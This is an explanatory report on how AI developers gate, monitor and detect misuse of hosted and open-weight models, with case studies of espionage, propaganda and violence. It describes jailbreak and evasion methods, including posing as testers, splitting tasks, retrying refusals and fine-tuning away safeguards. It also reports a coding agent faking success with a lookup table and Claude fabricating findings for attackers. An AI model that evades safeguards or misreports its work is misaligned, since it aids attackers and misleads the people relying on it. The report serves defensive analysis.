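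Anthropic now combines the two approaches. It offers Fable models to the public behind classifiers and keeps the Mythos models of the same class restricted. Glasswing's work has also expanded beyond access, and its partners now help rate how serious a jailbreak is.

### Rebuilding a restricted tool from its description

Vetting users achieves little if everyone else can get the same capability another way. In biology, some developers publish a paper about an AI tool but keep its code and weights private to protect sales or limit misuse. AISI and SecureBio tested whether coding agents, AI models that write and run programs over many steps, could rebuild such tools from the published papers.

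*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) had four agents try to rebuild three tools. One is a closed tool that designs molecules, which the researchers left unnamed because of commercial sensitivity. The other two are openly available. ProteinMPNN proposes protein sequences to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. For each attempt, the agents had training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. They also received either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. Each agent made three attempts per tool with the abstract and three with the full text, for 72 attempts in all.

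The researchers scored each rebuilt tool against the original:

reproduction fidelity = (score of rebuilt tool ÷ score of original tool) × 100%

On the closed tool, every agent averaged between 99.2% and 101.6%. This is limited evidence of success because the score measured only the share of proposed molecules that were chemically valid. A valid molecule may have no useful or harmful effect, and the original tool left almost no room for improvement on this measure.

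The agents differed more clearly on ProteinMPNN. Claude Opus 5 reached 112.5% on its best attempt with the full paper, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 97.7%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute scores above 100% to agents that optimised hard for one measure, not to better tools overall.

No agent clearly rebuilt the tested function of RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but had made a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a program that generates new ones. Opus 5 reached 60% at best, and its structures lacked one of the main shapes found in natural proteins. RFdiffusion3's published training code scored zero within the same 12 hours, so the time limit may explain some of the failures.

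An average attempt cost $12.73 for the closed tool and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3. Publishing less would not have helped much either. Agents averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper, and the paper made no useful difference on the closed tool. Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN from training, since an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with three of 24 on the closed tool.

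AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that controls on access to a closed tool may fail if people can reconstruct it from limited public information. The experiment supports this concern for some functions of fairly simple tools. But Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave the agents the training data, which a real imitator would have to find and prepare, so they recommend more study of controls on data. If a tool's dangerous capabilities come from a rare collection of pathogen data, guarding that collection could matter more than hiding the code.

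Refusals by the coding agents offer only partial protection. Claude Fable 5 refused to attempt the tasks, but the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T roughly matched the closed tool's score. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents could also help people modify existing biological tools for harm.

The same method is less of a threat to a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber, because training a frontier language model takes far more than one graphics processor and 12 hours. Attackers are more likely to wait for an open-weight model to catch up in hacking ability, which takes four to seven months according to AISI's recent figures. Trusted access can give defenders that much of a lead if enough of them are admitted.

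### Objections to trusted access, and the developers' replies

An identity check doesn't prevent misuse if someone else gets into the approved person's account. OpenAI has tightened logins in steps to guard against stolen accounts. From June 1, it required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to have login protection that resists phishing, which is tricking people into giving away their credentials. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that individual members who had not set up a hardware-backed passkey by September 1 would return to default access. This kind of passkey keeps a secret on a physical device and works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing a criminal can reuse.

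This does not stop a member from renting out an account along with the device, and it may not help if a criminal controls a computer where the member is already logged in. In those cases, OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and the threat of legal consequences. Companies are another weak point because one approval can cover a whole team, and under the May rules a company could simply attest that its own login system resisted phishing.

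Small organisations may struggle to get access. When OpenAI introduced a more permissive model in April, it first admitted vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and warned that admitting others would take time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A small hospital with one technician may lack both the time to apply and the staff to use the model. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that every team needs to be able to secure its systems and that nobody should be choosing "winners and losers".

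OpenAI has since tried to reach such defenders in other ways. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described a plan to let vetted security companies use the models on behalf of their customers, so the hospital would not have to apply for access itself. In February, OpenAI had offered $10 million in credits. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services around the world. The number of small defenders who end up with working access will be a better measure than these commitments.

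On September 23, OpenAI offered Daybreak access to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. The offer addresses the complaint that the programme serves only Americans, but foreign defenders still depend on the goodwill of a private company that chooses which governments to help in this way.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with the scheme because access requires monitoring. Testers have to prove their identity to OpenAI and then work under observation. The records of that work may include details of unrepaired flaws in a client's systems, which would make them highly valuable to a thief or a spy agency. Testers who find this unacceptable can run an open-weight model on their own computers, but then they lose the strongest capabilities and nobody monitors for misuse.

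Members can also lose access after they have built their work around it. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relayed reports from researchers in August that OpenAI had withdrawn their limited access under Trusted Access for Cyber. This secondhand summary has too little detail to establish how many people lost access or why. OpenAI's announcement of the new Daybreak tiers that month does not mention revocations or describe any outside body that could hear an appeal. A company needs to be able to remove a suspicious account quickly, but without independent review, a researcher has little protection against a mistake or against a company that would rather not help a rival or a critic.

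OpenAI has responded to the charge of gatekeeping by arguing for wider access. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that access should grow with trust and safeguards. OpenAI has also said it wants very few users to need the programme. So far it has widened access to its older models while putting stricter conditions on each stronger one, and Astra's best cyber features went first to the smallest group.

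## How is misuse found and stopped after it gets through?

Some misuse gets past refusals, classifiers and identity checks, and the developer has to find it in its own records. Software and staff review stored conversations, link related accounts, suspend them, and retrain the classifiers on the attack that got through. In serious cases the developer also has to decide whether to call the police.

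### Anthropic's design from 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out a plan for finding and stopping misuse that gets through. AI Safety Level 3 is the company's name for its protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

This approach depends on Anthropic's expectation that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If the company finds and fixes a jailbreak within days, the attacker loses most of that help. Anthropic acknowledged that a beginner might instead get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without the model, in which case the fix would come too late.

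Offline monitoring runs slower, more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards, when no user is waiting for an answer. It is meant to find jailbreaks in use and estimate how often people discover new ones. Anthropic planned to test this monitoring on the outsiders it pays to attack its classifiers. Because it already knows these people are attackers, it can check how many of them the monitoring catches. The company also hired contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys.

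When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it uses a language model to write many variations on it, then trains a new classifier on the enlarged set of examples. To test the method, researchers split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date. They trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, all the prompts came from the same exercise, so the newer ones may have resembled the older ones more than an outside attack would.

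Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic therefore expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days. If an attack exposed a basic weakness in the design, the fix could take weeks or months.

Retraining also made the classifier more likely to block harmless questions. On one set of advanced science questions, the share of biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless examples would probably fix this.

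The company predicted that a powerful, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. Someone working on a weapon for 90 days would then have such a jailbreak for at most 9 to 18 days. The prediction did not cover jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves.

### From single jailbreaks to patterns of behaviour

The 2025 design screened mainly for jailbreaks that extract knowledge about weapons. An attempt at hacking may be visible only across a series of requests, so OpenAI improved how well GPT-6 Astra's safeguards take several conversations into account. OpenAI also has a rapid-response team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks.

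OpenAI can switch on stricter refusals for high-risk accounts, along with closer monitoring that examines more of each account's activity at once. An honest security tester mistakenly treated as high-risk has some requests refused but keeps the account.

Investigations also improve the automated screening. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differed from the rest in how they organised the AI's work, rather than in their technical skill. The company then updated its classifiers and probes to detect the risky behaviour it had found.

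Closing one account achieves little if its owner has others, so investigators look for traits that accounts and websites share. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The sites appeared independent, but their owner had registered the addresses within a ten-week period and run the sites on shared infrastructure. Anthropic traced them to a single Claude account. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles, though few real readers had responded to them.

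Sometimes the first clue comes from outside the developer. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa, tipped off Anthropic about someone in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station. Claude had refused to name real people as militants, but the user continued with anonymous sources instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian group running romance and investment scams, which began with a lead from WhatsApp.

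To find misuse after it gets through, a company has to keep records. The parts of Anthropic's safety policy that deal with monitoring call for "any necessary retention of logs" but don't specify a period. If a weapons project takes months, a company that deleted every conversation after a week would only ever see a small part of it. But keeping conversations longer would also preserve the medical worries, business plans and private confessions of people who had done nothing wrong, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. Keeping only flagged conversations for longer would reduce that danger, but the company would lose the early history of any account that the classifiers missed at first.

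### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

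The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked innocent. The deception worked until their persistent activity triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could type.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its claims.

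Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long it ran before anyone noticed. The investigation then took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so the group may have kept using some accounts for part of that time.

The bans ended Claude's work for the attackers but could not remove them from networks they had already entered, and there was evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Only the victims could shut off that access, so Anthropic's warnings to them were at least as important as the bans. The company also improved its cyber classifiers and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

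### Russian and Iranian propaganda on ChatGPT

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the Russian group connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the Iranian group also used VPNs.

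The Russian group was trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It used ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but mostly to write progress reports for its superiors. Those reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the group's work outside ChatGPT. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get the operatives caught, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

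In their reports, the operatives took credit for some events they had not caused, but one hoax did spread widely. The operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to news of it. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The hoax took place in May, five months before OpenAI announced the bans.

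The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches to editors, and produce batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. Linvill thought AI had mattered more here than in the Russian case, because it made the writing authentic enough for real outlets to publish.

The earliest article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so outlets published the fake journalists for about 15 months, until roughly the time of the announcement. The ban stopped the operation from using OpenAI's models to edit its articles, but it didn't remove the articles already published. When NPR reported the story, one persona's posts were still on the US site Daily Kos, while another outlet, Middle East Monitor, had removed its fake authors' pages. OpenAI's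 announcement therefore probably did some good beyond the bans, because editors could learn from it what to look for.

### An attacker who used other people's accounts

A newer case shows how stolen accounts make bans less effective. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news media and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use Claude and have the use charged to the customer who owns the key. A custom program switched between keys and mixed the activist's requests with the owners' requests.

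Claude helped the activist develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in website software, and AI agents searched the targets' systems. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets. The agents took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns. The activist then built a dark web site where visitors could look up members of the targeted movement by name.

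Anthropic does not explain how it noticed this campaign. The activist kept it up for a month, a long time for one person, but each stolen key belonged to a real customer, so the account would have had a normal history. By the time Anthropic stopped the activist, the stolen data was already on a leak site. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group likewise used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Shutting off a stolen key stops the thief from using it but also interrupts the customer's business, and a thief who has other keys can switch to one of those.

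### When should a company tell the police?

Companies contacted the authorities about both the Claude spying campaign and the ChatGPT propaganda. Those decisions were relatively easy because the activity was already under way and the companies had plenty of evidence. It is harder to decide what to do about a user who writes about violence but has not yet hurt anyone.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

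O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then banned it but did not refer the user to the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by a law firm that has been pressing OpenAI to disclose what it knew. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

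After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered the account only after her name became public. A ban can also leave a company knowing less about a dangerous person, because it can no longer see what that person is writing, so the day it closes the account may be its last good chance to pass on a warning.

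O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company could refer the case, and experts in mental health and behaviour now helped assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on how readily its automated systems flag violence. OpenAI had begun work on the new criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

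OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the failure to alert the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The lawsuit claims that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The same month, an American journalist revealed some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

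The case for referring more users to the police is that a missed attack can't be undone, and that the police may know things the company doesn't. A chat about shooting people means more if officers have already visited the user's home or know there are guns in it. So the company only has to judge that someone with more information should look at the case, even if it isn't sure the user is dangerous.

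But most people who write about violence are not planning any. They may be angry, frightened, ill or writing a novel, and a reviewer has only their words to judge by. OpenAI argued after the shooting that referring users to the police too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Some visits could do much worse harm. Users who expect to be reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so it can't direct them to help. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also raises the broader concern of surveillance by companies and governments.

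The Tumbler Ridge case alone is not enough to settle this argument, because it became known only through how it ended. It shows that the old threshold missed one killer, but not how many harmless people the police would have visited under a looser one. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These will be most useful if they include how many accounts its staff reviewed and how often the police found a real danger.

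Loosening the threshold still seems right, from what OpenAI has described. Few people who plan an attack will type out the place, the weapon and the date, so a rule that requires all three will miss many of them. Human review and expert advice should prevent some of the false alarms. It would also help if every company published its threshold. The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic had not published a threshold when it reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to its chief executive.

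### Misuse that the companies never see

A company can report only the misuse it finds. The tips from WhatsApp and All Eyes on Wagner led to the discovery of operations that might otherwise have continued, and nobody knows how many others went unreported. A rising number of bans could therefore mean more misuse or better detection. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical.

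That report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in that period, apart from one case of distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The strict safeguards on those models may have worked, but attackers may also have chosen models that refused less, or hidden their activity better. Measuring how often the monitoring catches misuse, for example by hiring people to attempt it, would help distinguish these explanations, although criminals may behave differently from hired testers.

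It is equally hard to learn what banned users do next. Some come back, including a Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 and had to ban again a year later, according to its report *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). The group was also making videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that more and more of the attackers it caught seemed to be using several models. The French-speaking activist had agents check findings from different AI models, so losing access to Claude may not have ended the work.

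If a developer shares what it knows about a user it has banned, another developer might recognise them. This would not help if the user had switched to a downloaded open-weight model.

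## What can protect a model whose weights anyone can download?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer screen requests, ban users or recall the model, because the copies run on other people's computers. Refusal training stays with the weights, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can undo it. Refusal training doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to change when the model uses it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, restored suppressed abilities at negligible cost.

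Attackers may not need to retrain the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, according to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, but government testers had a similar experience with other open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that testers got around this by retrying a few times.

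A developer can still try to build a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or it can delay or cancel the release of the weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model's training data never included information on how to make a weapon, fine-tuning can't bring out hidden knowledge of it. An attacker has to train the model on the missing material, which takes data, computing power and some skill. To provide this protection, the developer has to filter the data before pretraining, the first stage of training.

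In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful text about CBRN weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. The models' accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, while useful abilities held up. For example, if a model had scored 45% on a test where guessing gives 25%, a drop of this size would cut its lead over guessing from 20 points to about 13, so it would still have a good deal of harmful knowledge.

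Researchers at the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and AISI then tested whether filtering could withstand an attacker. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text, while safeguards added after pretraining had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps. Filtering gave less protection when a user supplied the missing information in the prompt.

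In a University of Oxford (2025) press release, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim now looks too strong. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack of ten thousand training steps would take about ten hours on a high-end graphics processor and cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

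Maiwald and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and other institutions studied the same safeguard in protein language models. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings, and can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Such models speed up biotechnology but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

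The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. At every size, filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins but hardly changed their results on other proteins.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data reduced larger models' performance on those proteins more than smaller models'. The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it. On other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 with or without filtering.

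However, most of the lost ability was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models had been strongest. For the influenza family, the largest model's score fell by only 0.018. The team trained each model only once, and its tests measured skill at prediction, which may not reflect anyone's ability to cause harm.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing time cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and about $15 for a model with 650 million weights. If the cost keeps rising with model size, it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but at present it would deter hardly anyone. AISI describes filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

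These prices leave out the work of finding the data. Protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker could find them easily, but data on other dangerous subjects may be much harder to get. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to such data. They found that a model trained without data on one family of viruses learned little about that family from data on the others, which would make those controls more useful.

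When they fine-tuned the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests and 33% on another. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that simple probes can find dual-use signals inside filtered models. Guarding the excluded data would therefore slow attackers but not always stop them.

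The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that withholding large amounts of data from training is impractical and more likely to hinder research. The protein experiment partly eases this concern, because removing a small share of the data left work on other proteins nearly unharmed. But a vaccine researcher needs a model that works well on viruses. Few developers of specialised biology tools have so far been willing to give up some scientific usefulness for safety. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind on only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models, compared with 95% of leading language models.

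Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI said it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) nevertheless found that the Kimi model did about as well on three simulated networks as a model Anthropic had kept restricted since June. The reduction may have weakened the Kimi model, but its result was still the strongest AISI had seen from an open model.

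### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that has trained a model on dangerous material can try to remove the resulting knowledge, a technique called unlearning. It can also try to make the removal last through tamper-resistance training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model's weights so that the simulated attack recovers as little of it as possible.

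This is much cheaper than starting again with filtered data, but the results have been poor. *Deep Ignorance* reports that safeguards added after pretraining usually withstand at most a few dozen steps of further training, which is less than a hundredth of what its filtered models withstood. One likely reason is that the developer can rehearse only some attacks, while a real attacker can pick different data or settings and keep trying. A model that resisted all retraining would also be less useful to the honest people who download weights to adapt them.

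Another approach is to steer dangerous knowledge into a small, known part of the model during pretraining and delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that, unlike filtering, this can produce two models from one round of training, so the developer could keep the complete version for trusted users and publish the reduced one. An attacker with the right data might still be able to retrain the public version to recover the deleted knowledge, so the method needs the same tests as filtering.

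### Testing an altered version before release

Testing a model in the form the developer plans to publish reveals little about what an attacker could turn it into. The developer can learn more by attacking the model before releasing it.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in which it has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text.

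The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached "High" either. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as the altered model or nearly as well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

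OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker, so the test probably overstated what attackers could do with gpt-oss at the time. But it may understate what they can do later, because they can keep the weights for years while fine-tuning gets cheaper and data and tools improve. A developer can't take back released weights, so it should leave a safety margin for that progress.

Testing an altered version of the model also does not protect anyone by itself. If the altered version is dangerous, the developer still has to filter the model's training data or keep the weights private.

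### Releasing in stages, or withholding the weights

In a staged release, the developer first offers a hosted version, which it can monitor and switch off, and publishes the weights after there has been time to look for problems. Moonshot has released its recent models this way. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Moonshot launched a hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

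The hosted stage gave governments a chance to test Kimi K3. On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). This result was reassuring, but an alarming one would have left Moonshot four days to change a plan it had already announced. Staging works better when the developer sets the date of the second stage only after seeing the test results.

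Withholding the weights is the only measure here that keeps the developer's monitoring and bans in place. It also lets the developer choose who gets the model first. For example, Fasano and colleagues report that members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

But one company can withhold only its own model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 test attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Vonk. An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

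### How far behind are open-weight models?

The head start lasts until open models catch up, and published estimates of this lag range from about three to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. To measure hacking ability, AISI ran its own exercises, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate Epoch AI index.

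| Estimate | Date (2026) | Skill and open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General, best models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | General, Amazon Ergo (best US open model) | 177 days |

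Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different skills. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out, but it scored less than half as high as top US models on the government hacking tests. Within hacking, the gap also depends on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack with 32 steps.

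The gap also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made just after a release will look small. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model had not changed.

The measured gap between open and closed models can also depend on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may inflate open models' scores on the public tests. All these comparisons leave out closed models that companies have not shown to anyone, so open models are probably further behind the best private systems.

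The evidence best fits a gap of roughly four to seven months between open-weight and closed models in hacking ability. In AISI's latest tests, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June. This gap may change. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai may have built GLM-5.2 partly by distillation from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If so, better protection against distillation could slow the developers of open-weight models.

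### What defenders can do with a few months

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. This is right in the long run, because no safeguard on a hosted model can keep an ability from attackers once they can download another model that has it. But Glasswing's members found 10,000 flaws, which shows that a delay of a few months can be useful.

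Finding a flaw helps only if the fix reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing the code for a fix and users receiving the update. An attacker can study the published fix to work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 did this on its own for six recent Firefox browser releases. For about $1,000 of computing per release, it built attacks that could read a person's files after one visit to a web page.

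When updates are slow, attackers can therefore exploit a flaw that defenders discovered. Software makers can shorten this window by releasing a fix as soon as they publish the flaw, and organisations can install updates faster. Attackers may also be able to afford more attempts with open models. AISI estimated that one run of its 32-step exercise cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models in its comparison.

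Once an open model has an ability, blocking that ability in a hosted model protects much less and still gets in the way of honest users. Anthropic followed this reasoning in its rule for Fable 5, which allowed searches for flaws that other models could already find.

### Benefits of open weights and the argument about marginal risk

Open weights have advantages that a hosted service cannot fully match. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately, without sending data to the developer, and can adapt them to particular tasks. If a hospital builds its work around a downloaded model, the developer can't alter or withdraw it. Safety researchers also need access to weights for some experiments, including some of AISI's own.

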